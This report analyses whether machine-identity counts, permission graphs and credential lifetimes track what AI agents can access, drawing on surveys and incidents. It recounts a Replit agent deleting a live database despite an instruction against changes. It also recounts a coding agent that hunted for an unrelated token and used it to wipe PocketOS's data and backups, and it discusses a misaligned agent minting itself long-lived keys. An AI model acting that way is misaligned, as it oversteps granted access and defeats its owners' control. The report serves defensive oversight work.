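Miller notes that readers often conclude that the calculation is never possible, when the paper shows only that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make it impossible. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they admitted that such systems aren't very realistic. They also showed that the answer can always be computed if no command can create new users, programs or files, although this may take far too long. In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects the main theorem.

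A company with AI agents can choose access rules that are simple enough to check, which matters because no checker works for every conceivable set of rules. An agent that can create accounts and grant rights is likely to be much harder to assess than one that can't.

Even a perfect answer to the 1976 question would miss the code-proposing agent's effect on the live servers. The agent never gains the right to change them, so the table never shows a leak. The pipeline makes the change with its own rights, as it should.

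### What the tools calculate instead

Commercial tools do a more limited analysis. Veza describes its product as a graph that connects identities to groups, roles, policies and access lists, and works out which actions each identity can take on which resources. It also searches for paths to sensitive data. For example, an agent might belong to a developers' group that can take on a deployment role, and that role might be able to write to the live database. The tool can follow those links and report that the agent can write to the database. Following links is fast even in a very large graph, and it finds much of the access that someone reading only the agent's own entries would miss.

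The result is what Veza calls effective permissions, which its *Identity Is the New Control Plane* defines as entitlements that give an active ability to create, read, write or delete a resource. Effective permissions are narrower than effective access. The code-proposing agent's effective permission is to create a proposal. A tool could identify more access than that only if somebody supplied the fact that the pipeline installs whatever the reviewer approves, because no access list records how a program behaves. Nor does any access list record that an employee pastes an agent's suggested commands into a terminal without reading them.

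Such tools also start from the credentials an agent is supposed to have. But an agent may find others, such as the orphaned credentials that NIST warns about, so it can potentially use any working key in the files, logs and messages it can read. A permission graph lists such a key's access under the key's proper owner, so an analyst has to add links from the agent to every place where it might find one.

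### A short list, but not a list of AI

Privilege data can show a security team which of a company's million machine identities to check first. In a few weeks, one team could look into the hundred with the most privileges and find out whether an AI agent can use each one, directly or by prompting another program to act. If Veza's proportions are roughly right, these identities would hold most of the company's cloud permissions. Unit 42's 99% and Microsoft's 50% date from 2022 and 2023, before companies used agents widely, so excessive privileges today aren't evidence that AI is responsible for them.

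The team would have to ask because permission lists don't contain the answer. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's request can involve four different parties: the one that chooses the action, the user who wanted the task done, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. A permission list covers what the credential allows, so if the deployment pipeline is one of the powerful hundred, its entry is the same whether engineers or a model write the changes it installs.

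The agent that writes those changes wouldn't be among the hundred, because its only permission looks harmless. The team would find the agent only by starting from the pipeline and tracing back to everyone and everything that can trigger it.

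## What do credential lifetimes measure?

Counts and permission lists describe a system at one moment, but what an AI agent can do with a key also depends on how long the key works. Lifetimes also affect the counts. If a company replaces year-long keys with 15-minute tokens, its credential count will drop sharply, even if its agents do the same work as before.

### Creation, lifetime and stock

The rule that connects these quantities comes from the mathematics of queues. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive, multiplied by the average time each one stays:

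*L* = *λW*

Little's law, *L* = *λW*, is named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961. For credentials, *L* is the average number in existence, *λ* is the number created per day and *W* is the average lifetime in days. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a shorter proof that works for any limited period.

A small example shows why Little's law holds. If a company creates five keys over ten days and each expires after four days, the keys are valid for a total of 20 key-days, or an average of two keys over the ten days. Multiplying the creation rate of half a key per day by the four-day lifetime also gives two. The results match because both calculations use the same 20 key-days. Little explains that a customer standing in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. Similarly, a key in an inventory is also getting older.

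The table applies the rule to a company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, each with a new credential, and to another that runs 1,000 websites, each with one certificate.

| Credential | Created per day | Lifetime | In existence at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one agent task | 1,000 | 15 minutes | About 10 |
| Key for one agent task | 1,000 | 90 days | 90,000 |
| Key for one agent task | 1,000 | 365 days | 365,000 |
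| Website certificate, old limit | 2.5 | 398 days | 1,000 |
| Website certificate, 2029 limit | 21 | 47 days | 1,000 |

The agents do the same 1,000 tasks a day in each of the first three rows, but the number of credentials in existence varies by a factor of 35,000. If the agents all shared one permanent key, there would be only one credential.

A change in credential lifetime can look like a trend. If the company switches from 15-minute tokens to year-long keys, its count will climb by about 1,000 a day for a year and then level off. Its quarterly reports during that year would show rapid growth in the credentials that agents hold, even though the agents' workload never changed.

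Little points out that anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third. A machine-to-human ratio gives only the stock, so a rise in it could mean that companies are creating more identities or that they are keeping them longer. Little's law applies to identities as well as credentials. A company that creates 100 service accounts a month and deletes each after a year has 1,200 of them. If the person who deletes them leaves and accounts then last two years, the number will double to 2,400, even though no more software needs them.

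### More certificates, same websites

Web certificates are the opposite case. As their lifetimes shrink, the number created rises sharply while the number in existence stays about the same. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, is lowering the limits on those lifetimes. Issuers passed its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) by 25 votes to none, with five abstentions, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it.

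The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* allow a maximum lifetime of 398 days for certificates issued before 15 March 2026 and 200 days for those issued from that date. The limit drops to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029.

The ballot's reasons for the change are unrelated to AI. The facts in a certificate are true on the day it is issued but become more likely to be out of date as it ages. Cancelling a certificate early doesn't reliably help, because the systems that notify browsers of cancellations often fail or respond slowly. The rules cover only certificates for servers that people reach over the internet, so a company's internal certificates can still last for years.

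In practice, companies renew certificates before they expire. *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2026) describes the plans of Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues certificates through automated software. Let's Encrypt expects customers to renew a 90-day certificate at around day 60 and a 45-day certificate at around day 30. A customer with 15,000 certificates would therefore go from 250 renewals a day to 500. By Little's law, the number of valid certificates would be 22,500 in both cases (250 × 90 and 500 × 45). This is more than 15,000 because each old certificate stays valid for a while after it is replaced.

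Let's Encrypt already offers an even shorter option, a six-day certificate, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. A customer who renewed these certificates after four days would need 3,750 a day for the same 15,000.

Let's Encrypt limits how quickly a customer can obtain certificates for new domain names, but as Hoffman-Andrews explains, renewals don't count towards that limit. An analyst could likewise separate growth from renewal by counting the distinct names on certificates instead of the certificates.

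### How old are the credentials?

A machine identity's age can show that it was not created for an AI agent. Cabra reports that 7.5% of the machine identities Entro found in its customers' cloud systems in the first half of 2025 were between five and ten years old. They date from between 2015 and 2020, before today's AI agents existed. Over 2% of active secrets were more than ten years old. Cabra compares these ages with median job tenure, which is 3.9 years, so the people who set up many of these identities have probably left their jobs.

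Old items are always scarce in a fast-growing stock, so a share of 7.5% is larger than it may sound. Entro's count of machine identities grew by 44% in a year. If it had grown that fast for ten years and nobody had deleted anything, about 13.5% of the identities would be between five and ten years old. The share Entro found is more than half of that. The comparison is rough, because growth surely varied over the decade and Entro's customers changed, but it suggests that companies keep a large share of the identities they create.

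The ages in an inventory are also a poor guide to what a company usually creates. Suppose a company creates 1,000 15-minute tokens every day and one ten-year key every month. After ten years, a scan will find about ten tokens and 120 keys, so 92% of the results will be ten-year keys, even though more than 99.99% of the credentials the company creates are tokens. Little's law applies to each type separately, so the average number of each in the inventory is its creation rate multiplied by its lifetime, and the keys last long enough to outnumber the tokens.

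Nor does an old identity rule out AI access, since an agent may have taken over the account, as the backup agent did.

Credentials that have leaked can last nearly as long as those that haven't. GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed were working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so only about 9% of those working in January 2025 had stopped working a year later. At that rate, half of those still working in January 2026 would last until about 2033.

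These credentials had leaked in public, so their owners had a strong reason to cancel them. Some owners probably never learned of the leak, and others may have abandoned the project without closing the account. The set also leaves out credentials that owners cancelled before GitGuardian first tested them, so the share of all leaked credentials that still work must be lower. Still, any agent that can search the web or read old code could come across a working one.

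### How do companies handle agents' credentials?

Neither Entro nor GitGuardian separated agents' credentials from the rest in these results. For agents in particular, the evidence comes from surveys. Baron reports how often respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said their organisations rotate agents' credentials, meaning that they replace them with new ones:

| How often agents' credentials change | Share of respondents |
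|---|---|
| Continuously or at each use | 20% |
| Daily or weekly | 17% |
| Monthly or less often | 21% |
| Rarely or never | 9% |
| Unsure | 33% |

Of the respondents who gave a frequency, 55% said at least weekly. That is better than the general state of machine credentials would suggest, but people who know the answer may work at more careful organisations. The category "monthly or less often" is also very broad, since it covers both a 30-day key and a two-year key.

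A second survey, Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, covers 400 IT and security leaders and had more worrying results. Every organisation used some form of persistent credential for its agents (presumably excluding the 6% that didn't report using agents), and only 45% used short-lived credentials at all. Just 44% said they knew where all their agents' credentials were stored.

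The 100% figure depends on an unusually wide definition of persistent credentials. Akeyless, which sells credential management software, includes API keys, static secrets, OAuth tokens and service accounts. But many OAuth tokens expire within an hour, and a service account is an identity, which can use short-lived tokens. A company whose agents all use service accounts with 15-minute tokens could therefore count as using both persistent and short-lived credentials. With a definition this wide, a figure near 100% is unsurprising. The 45% figure is more informative because it implies that most organisations with agents have no short-lived credentials for them.

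The SANS survey asked about machine credentials in general. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it covered more than 500 security professionals, and the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 85% of them were in the United States. Greene's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026) states that sponsors paid for the research but had no part in designing or analysing it. The sponsors' limited role sets the survey apart from most others in this field.

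SANS reports that 92% of organisations "fail to rotate the majority" of their machine credentials every 90 days, but its own numbers don't support this. The 92% is everyone except the 8% who rotate more than three quarters of their credentials that often. Greene reports that 59% rotate fewer than half, and ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* adds that 15% don't know. If all three figures come from the same question, the remaining 18% rotate between half and three quarters, which is a majority, so the share that fails to rotate the majority is between 59% and 74%. ITPro's article also omits the words "the majority", so its readers could conclude that 92% of organisations don't rotate any credentials every 90 days.

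Even 59% is a lot. A plausible explanation from SANS, reported by ITPro, is that teams leave powerful keys unchanged for months or years because they fear that replacing a key will break a program that still uses the old one. An agent given one of these old keys also gets long-lived access.

More frequent rotation would reduce that problem but inflate some counts. A company that replaces 1,000 keys every 90 days instead of once a year creates about 4,000 keys a year instead of 1,000. No program gains any access, because each new key belongs to the same account and has the same permissions as the key it replaces.

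### Access that outlasts its purpose

Lifetimes do measure how long access continues after the reason for it has gone, which matters a good deal. Suppose each of the 1,000 daily agent tasks takes ten minutes. By Little's law, about seven tasks are running at any moment. With 15-minute tokens, about ten credentials exist, so three or four belong to finished tasks. With year-long keys, 365,000 exist and all but about seven belong to finished tasks, so the company's credential count almost entirely measures credentials that are no longer needed.

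How much those leftovers add to an agent's possible access depends on what they open. If every key opens the same mailbox, 365,000 keys give no more access than one, although more keys mean more places to find one. Suppose instead that each key opens one customer's file. An agent that found every working credential could then read about ten files if the company uses 15-minute tokens, and up to 365,000 if it uses year-long keys.

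Researchers have measured leftover access most carefully for web certificates. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) looked for certificates whose keys were held by someone who should no longer represent the website. One of their cases closely resembles delegated access. A firm hires a content delivery network, a company that serves other firms' websites from its own computers, and the network obtains a certificate for the firm's site. When the firm switches suppliers, the old network still has the key and could impersonate the site until the certificate expires.

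Ma and colleagues call the time between the change and the expiry date the "zombie period". They found that this kind of move left stale certificates for about 7,700 domains a day, and that changes of domain ownership added another 1,200. They couldn't tell from their data how many of the old key holders misused the certificates, though known malicious actors controlled some of them.

They also simulated a 90-day limit. Their introduction says it reduced the total number of days certificates were stale by 29% to 67%, while their abstract gives a 75% decrease in this kind of access. Cutting a lifetime from 398 days to 90 reduces it by 77%, so the lower results probably reflect certificates that already lasted 90 days or less. On any of these figures, shorter lifetimes remove a lot of leftover access without anyone having to notice it.

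Companies often leave other access in place in the same way. Palo Alto Networks found that, on average, only 39% of organisations' privileged access is granted when someone needs it and removed afterwards. Most of the rest is presumably standing access, which stays valid whether or not anyone is using it. One respondent said logins often remain active for years after a project ends. The 39% is a manager's estimate and covers people as well as software, so the figure for agents alone could be quite different.

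### A short token can belong to a long grant

A short credential lifetime limits a thief much more than it limits the owner. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives "limiting the scope of compromise" as one reason for the shorter lifetimes. A thief who copies a website's key can use it only until the certificate expires. The owner's software renews the certificate automatically, so the website runs for years without a break.

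Someone who steals a certificate's private key may keep their access even after the certificate expires. Ayrey and Leon, writing for the company Truffle Security, found that some widely used software keeps the same private key when it obtains a new certificate, so the stolen key works with the new certificate too.

Agents' tokens often work in a similar way. Under OAuth, an application can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. An agent can therefore keep access to a mailbox all year by using 35,040 access tokens in a row, each valid for 15 minutes. Someone who steals one of these access tokens can use the mailbox for at most 15 minutes, unless they also steal the refresh token.

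This difference matters to anyone worried about misaligned AI, because a misaligned agent doesn't need to steal credentials. It already holds them legitimately, and the agent software renews its tokens as it would for any other agent. It could also do a great deal of damage before the first renewal. Deleting a database may take only seconds, and if the agent has permission to create credentials, it could use a 15-minute token to make itself a key that lasts for years.

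Short-lived tokens still make an agent easier to stop. Once someone withdraws its right to renew, its existing tokens expire within 15 minutes, even if nobody knows how many there are or where they went. A year-long key keeps working until someone finds and cancels it. Cancelling only the current token does little to stop the agent, because it can request another. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 49% of organisations said they would disable an agent's identity to cut off its access, and 49% would cancel its active tokens. Respondents could choose both, so it isn't clear how many would rely on cancelling tokens alone.

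Someone has to notice a problem before they can stop renewing an agent's credentials. Respondents to Akeyless' survey estimated that detecting a compromised agent takes 14 hours on average, long enough to renew a 15-minute credential 56 times. Detection could take longer for a misaligned agent that nobody has broken into, because there may be no stolen password or strange login to raise an alarm.

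A credential's lifetime limits the agent itself when renewal depends on a new decision. For example, the company could issue a new token only while the task is still open, or only after an employee approves another hour. Without such a condition, the token's lifetime is a poor guide to how long the access lasts. If the backup agent gets a new 15-minute token whenever it asks, with no end date, its owner can truthfully report an average credential lifetime of 15 minutes even though the agent's access is indefinite.

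## Do identity counts predict incidents involving AI agents?

If machine identity counts tracked the access given to AI, companies with more machine identities should have more incidents involving AI agents, at least among companies of similar size and type. The relationship would never be exact, because an incident also requires something to go wrong, such as a theft or an agent choosing a bad action. But a count unrelated to later incidents would be of little use as an early warning.

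To test whether identity counts predict incidents, a researcher would need to know how many machine identities each company has, what privileges those identities hold, and what incidents involving AI agents the company has had. The data would have to cover several years, so that the counts came before the incidents they might predict. No public study appears to have such data.

Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose 10% of companies with few machine identities have a damaging incident in a year, compared with 13% of companies with many. The study would need about 1,800 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

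Palo Alto Networks comes closest in one respect, because it asked the same people about machine identities and breaches in its 2026 survey. But it doesn't publish separate breach rates for companies with high and low ratios. Even if it did, one manager would have given both answers at the same time, and the ratio would be an estimate.

### A breach rate of 90%, 71% or 10%

In that survey, 90% of organisations reported a successful identity-related breach in the past 12 months. With a rate this high, the half of the sample with more machine identities can't have a much higher breach rate than the half with fewer. If every organisation without a breach were in the second half, the rates would be 100% and 80%, so even the strongest possible relationship would make the first half only 1.25 times as likely to have had a breach. The halves could differ more on repeated breaches. Overall, 76% of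 organisations reported at least three, so the same split could give rates of 100% and 52%.

*The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, gives a breach rate of 71%. Vanson Bourne, the research firm that Palo Alto Networks also used, interviewed 5,000 IT and security managers for the report in the first quarter of 2026. The gap between the two companies' surveys is wider for repeated breaches, since only about 37% of Sophos' sample reported three or more.

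Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so its sample lacks the largest companies. The questions differed too. Sophos asked whether the organisation had had any identity-related breach and, if so, how many. Palo Alto's figure covers "multiple identity-related breach categories", which Palo Alto doesn't list. People usually remember more when they go through a list, and one event could fit two categories, such as the takeover of a service account with a stolen password.

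Sophos' definition of a breach is also broad. Of the organisations that had one, 85% said they had stopped their most significant attack before it did any damage. The number that had not was 510, or 10% of the whole sample. The share of organisations with an identity breach is therefore 90%, 71% or 10%, depending on the definition.

The 10% would be the best figure to compare with identity counts, but Sophos didn't make that comparison. Its results by sector provide only weak evidence. Technology and telecoms companies had the lowest overall breach rate, at 63%, and energy companies and utilities had the highest, at 80%. Technology companies presumably have more machine identities per employee, so a simple link between counts and breaches would have produced the opposite order. But they probably also have better security teams, which could easily hide a real link.

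Sophos asked about causes only in the 510 organisations that failed to stop an attack. Respondents could choose more than one cause, and 43% chose an employee who was tricked into giving up credentials, while 41% chose weak management of machine identities, such as keys left in code or service accounts left over from old connections. The 41% is 207 organisations, or 4% of the sample, although Sophos' summary describes it as 41% of "identity breaches". Those organisations blamed how they managed machine identities, which isn't the same as having too many. No option was specific to AI agents.

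### AI with too many privileges

Two smaller surveys asked about AI directly. Teleport (2026), which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, commissioned interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations whose AI systems had excessive privileges, 76% reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the privileges it needed for the task.

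Teleport measured the share of organisations that had at least one incident, but describes the result as 4.5 times more incidents. Its data can't show how many more incidents the first group had.

The overall incident rate was 59%, and rates of 76% and 17% average to that only if about 71% of organisations were in the over-privileged group. Pitts (2026) reports a very similar share in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, where 70% of respondents said AI systems often get more access than a human would in the same role. Most of these, 51% of all respondents, said "slightly" more. The over-privileged group is therefore probably everyone who said AI systems get more access, even if only slightly more. It would have about 145 organisations, and the other group about 60, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 59-point gap in incident rates.

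But excessive privileges may not have caused all of it. Pitts also reports that 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident, compared with 33% of the others. Confidence alone can hardly cause that many incidents, and Pitts suggests that confident organisations have deployed more complex agents. If so, those organisations would probably give AI more access and have more incidents, even if the extra access did no harm.

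Hindsight could also widen the gap. A manager who has just investigated an incident knows what the AI system could reach and may be more likely to call that access excessive.

The survey's categories are also loose. The 59% figure combines confirmed incidents (35%) with suspected ones (24%). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included machine-to-machine communication and compliance automation, so some of what it counted as AI may have been ordinary automation.

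Managers' answers about privileges also vary widely with the wording of the question. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) and the security company Cequence. Of those surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the least access they needed. Researchers could therefore classify most of these companies as either careful or careless, depending on which answer they used.

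Teleport's result is still the best public evidence that privileges are related to AI incidents. Teleport also found a much weaker link between incidents and fixed credentials, such as passwords and long-lived keys. Organisations that relied heavily on these credentials had an incident rate of 67%, compared with 47% for those that didn't. Neither comparison involves the number of identities.

### Agents that share credentials

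VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports a June 2026 survey of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. Of these, 18% had a confirmed security incident involving an agent and another 36% had a near miss. The 54% in the headline combines the two. In 69% of the organisations, at least some agents shared credentials.

Of the 74 organisations with shared credentials, 47 (64%) had an incident or near miss, compared with nine (41%) of the 22 where every agent had its own identity. VentureBeat acknowledges that this is an association and that the second group is small, but says a gap of 23 points "suggests significance". The gap falls just short of significance by the usual standard, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 46 points and so includes zero. If two more of the 22 organisations had reported a near miss, the gap would have been 14 points. The respondents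 were also self-selected, so even a much larger sample wouldn't necessarily represent companies in general.

If the association between account sharing and incidents is real, organisations with fewer identities per agent would have more incidents, because sharing accounts keeps the number of identities down. The association is plausible because a shared account needs enough permissions for every agent that uses it, and each agent then gets all of them.

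### Companies with more agents have more of everything

Companies that use many AI agents could have many shared credentials and many incidents without one causing the other. Suppose 100 companies have five agents each and another 100 companies have 100 agents each. Every agent has a 5% chance of using a shared credential and, independently, a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year.

About 23 of the small users and 99 of the large ones will have at least one shared credential. About 5% of the small users and 63% of the large ones will have an incident. A survey of all 200 companies would find an incident rate of 53% among those with shared credentials and 5% among the rest. This gap is larger than the one VentureBeat found, even though sharing has no effect on incidents in this example.

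A comparison based on identity counts would have the same problem. A company with more employees has more accounts, more agents and more chances for something to go wrong. Dividing by the number of employees, as the machine-to-human ratio does, removes only part of this effect, because companies of the same size can run very different numbers of agents. Comparing incidents per agent would be better, but these surveys don't publish that figure.

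There is some evidence that larger organisations are more likely to have incidents. In VentureBeat's survey, 49% of organisations with up to 1,000 employees had an incident or near miss, compared with 63% of larger ones, though with only about 36 larger organisations this difference could be chance. But the gap between sharers and non-sharers was concentrated among the smaller organisations, so headcount can't be the whole explanation.

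Larger companies may face more attacks but also be better at stopping them. Among the organisations in Sophos' survey that had a breach, 11% to 12% of those with more than 1,000 employees failed to stop their worst attack, compared with 16% to 19% of smaller ones. A count could therefore appear to predict incidents in a survey that includes near misses, but not in one that includes only incidents that caused damage.

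### Three incidents

Individual cases can't establish rates, but they can show how many credentials an incident required and how far those credentials reached.

**Salesloft Drift, August 2025.** Drift is an AI chat agent for sales enquiries. Companies connect it to Salesforce, where many keep customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that hackers broke into Drift's owner, Salesloft, and stole the OAuth and refresh tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the hackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

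Each of those organisations might have listed Drift only once among thousands of entries in its inventory, and one working token could have been enough to get in. The AI model had no part in the theft, because the hackers used the tokens themselves. They would have got the same data with tokens issued to an ordinary program that had the same access.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the software platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the database had records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent not to make further changes without explicit permission.

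Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit and used the platform's own database, as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains. The agent's access to live data therefore seems to have come with the product. Lemkin probably never had to create an account or issue a key for the agent, so SaaStr would have had neither to count in an inventory. Replit later recovered the data.

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test system when a credential didn't match. The agent searched for another one and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete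 the storage volume that held the database and backups at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no way to limit a token to particular operations. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that this one token gave access to far more than its purpose required.

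PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and on a Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the rentals. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions can be undone for 48 hours.

| Case | Who used the access | Credentials involved | What the access reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Hackers | Possibly one token per company | Salesforce data at up to 700 or more organisations |
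| Replit | The agent | Apparently none beyond the platform's own | One app's live database |
| PocketOS | The agent | One existing token, made for another purpose | Everything in a hosting account |

A high or rising count at the affected company would not have been a useful warning in any of these cases. At PocketOS, the agent gained access to the live system by finding an existing token, without anyone creating a new identity or credential. A permission list would have helped, since it could have shown in advance that a token for managing domains could also delete databases.

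These cases are famous, though, and a single dramatic mistake attracts more attention than a slow leak from hundreds of neglected accounts. The number of credentials mattered more in a later attack on Railway itself, because each additional key in a store of credentials is another that an intruder can steal. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that attackers got into Railway's systems in October 2026 and decrypted stored settings from at most 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Developers often keep keys in such settings. TechRadar reports that the attackers took customers' keys for AI services and cloud platforms, and that the stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use.

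### Theft and misuse

In the Drift incident and the October attack on Railway, outsiders stole credentials and used them. In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, an agent did damage by misusing credentials that the system accepted as valid. The difference matters to anyone who wants early warning about misaligned AI. Theft depends on how well a company guards its credentials and can happen even if its agents behave perfectly, but better protection against outsiders does little to prevent misuse, which depends on what the agent chooses to do.

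Misuse doesn't prove misalignment either. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the PocketOS agent lists the rules it broke, but a model's explanation after the fact is not reliable evidence of why it acted. The agent may have deleted the volume because it was mistaken about which system the volume belonged to.

Thefts can still show how much access an AI product has been given, because the software running Drift could have done anything the hackers could do with Drift's tokens. The thefts revealed how much data hundreds of companies had opened to one AI product.

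Most surveys of AI incidents combine theft and misuse, including two that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for security companies. The first, for Token Security, covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers. The second, for Zenity, appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The EMA survey was more specifically about agents that went beyond what their owners intended, according to Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026).

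| Survey | What counted | Share of organisations | Theft or misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Token Security | A security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow | 65% | Either |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident related to an AI agent | Nearly half | Either |
| EMA, in Mascellino | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% | Misuse, including harmless cases |
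| Teleport | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% | Either |
| VentureBeat | A confirmed incident or a near miss | 54% | Either |

The two 65% figures measure different things, so their agreement is a coincidence. An agent that opens a folder it doesn't need for its task has acted outside its scope, but few companies would call that a security incident. The Alliance's own two surveys covered nearly the same question, yet their results differ by more than 15 points. If the definition and the sample can change the incident rate that much, the effect of a 20% difference in identity counts would be very hard to detect by comparing surveys.

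### Do more identities mean more unwatched ones?

Security teams can still reasonably care about the count, because they can review only a limited number of identities. If a team can review 10,000 machine identities a year and the company has 12,000, the team misses 2,000. If the count then grows by 17%, to 14,000, the number missed doubles to 4,000.

Sophos makes a similar argument about AI agents, which it says multiply machine identities and hold access that rarely expires. Abandoned projects could add to the problem. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that companies have paused, ended or abandoned 30% of their AI agent pilots, and that most of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. The PocketOS token was similarly neglected. It was sitting in a file, and nobody at the company knew what it could do.

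Sophos' survey offers some support for the link between neglect and breaches. Of all the organisations surveyed, 34% rotate or audit their machine identities at least weekly, compared with 24% of the 207 that blamed a damaging attack on weak management of those identities. These figures imply that about 2.9% of the organisations that do so at least weekly had such an attack, compared with 4.8% of the others. Part of that difference may arise because someone who blames a breach on weak management is also likely to report infrequent checks.

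None of this shows that the total number of identities matters. The argument assumes that a team's capacity stays fixed as the count grows, but a company that automates its reviews can check 14,000 identities as easily as 12,000. Most neglected identities may also be fairly harmless, because a few identities hold most of the permissions in Veza's data. The count of machine identities also misses some unwatched access, such as that of the agents Markovic describes, which run on employees' own credentials. The evidence supports looking for neglected credentials with wide permissions, which a small company can have as easily as a large one.

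## Which other measurements come closer to what AI agents can do?

An inventory of machine identities lists accounts but doesn't show which of them an AI agent can use. Some researchers have started instead with the tools that developers build for agents. A tool is a single function that an agent can call, such as "read file" or "send email", and an MCP server offers a set of them. Many developers publish their servers, so anyone can collect and count the tools.

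The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, has used such a collection to follow changes over time. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analysed 177,436 tools from servers that developers created between November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, and February 2026. The study is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England and aimed partly to spot early signs of agents making payments.

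### Sorting the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from Smithery, a public registry. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to remove documentation and unrelated code, then kept only the 19,388 servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools.

The model then sorted the tools into three kinds, which identity counts do not distinguish. Perception tools let an agent read data or search the web. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, help it plan or analyse. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning did the same sorting by hand and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model classed 51% of the published tools as perception,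 13% as reasoning and 36% as action.

### From reading to acting

Stein's main result is that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the study, gives 24% as the starting point. Neither document explains the difference, but it is small compared with the rise. Among servers from registered companies, action tools' share rose from 21% to 71%.

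Stein measured use by downloads, matching 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to monthly figures from npm and PyPI, two registries from which developers install software. The figures cover whole servers, so Stein assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 100 people install a server with four reading tools, and another 100 install a browser server with 15 action tools and five reading tools. The method would count 1,500 uses of action tools out of 2,400, or 63%, even if none of these people ever started an agent.

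The result depends largely on a few popular products. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the npm downloads, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably change the trend. Much of the growth in action tools came from servers that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

Downloads can also rise without any agent gaining access. A company that starts its coding agent on a fresh virtual machine for each of 200 jobs a day could download the same server 6,000 times in a month. A developer who installs the server once and uses it all year adds one download, and someone who turns on a ready-made connector in a chatbot adds none. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, but the figures don't show how much of that growth came from repeat installs. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out, not what companies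 run routinely.

The same caution applies to the finding that software development and other IT work made up 67% of tools and 90% of downloads, because the people who install packages from npm are developers. On Smithery, which also records the use of remote servers, Stein puts the share at 80%.

### Tools that can pay

Payments are the study's main example of a high-stakes action. According to the institute's blog post, the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 in January 2026. In the paper, which covers one more month, the number rises from 47 to 1,578.

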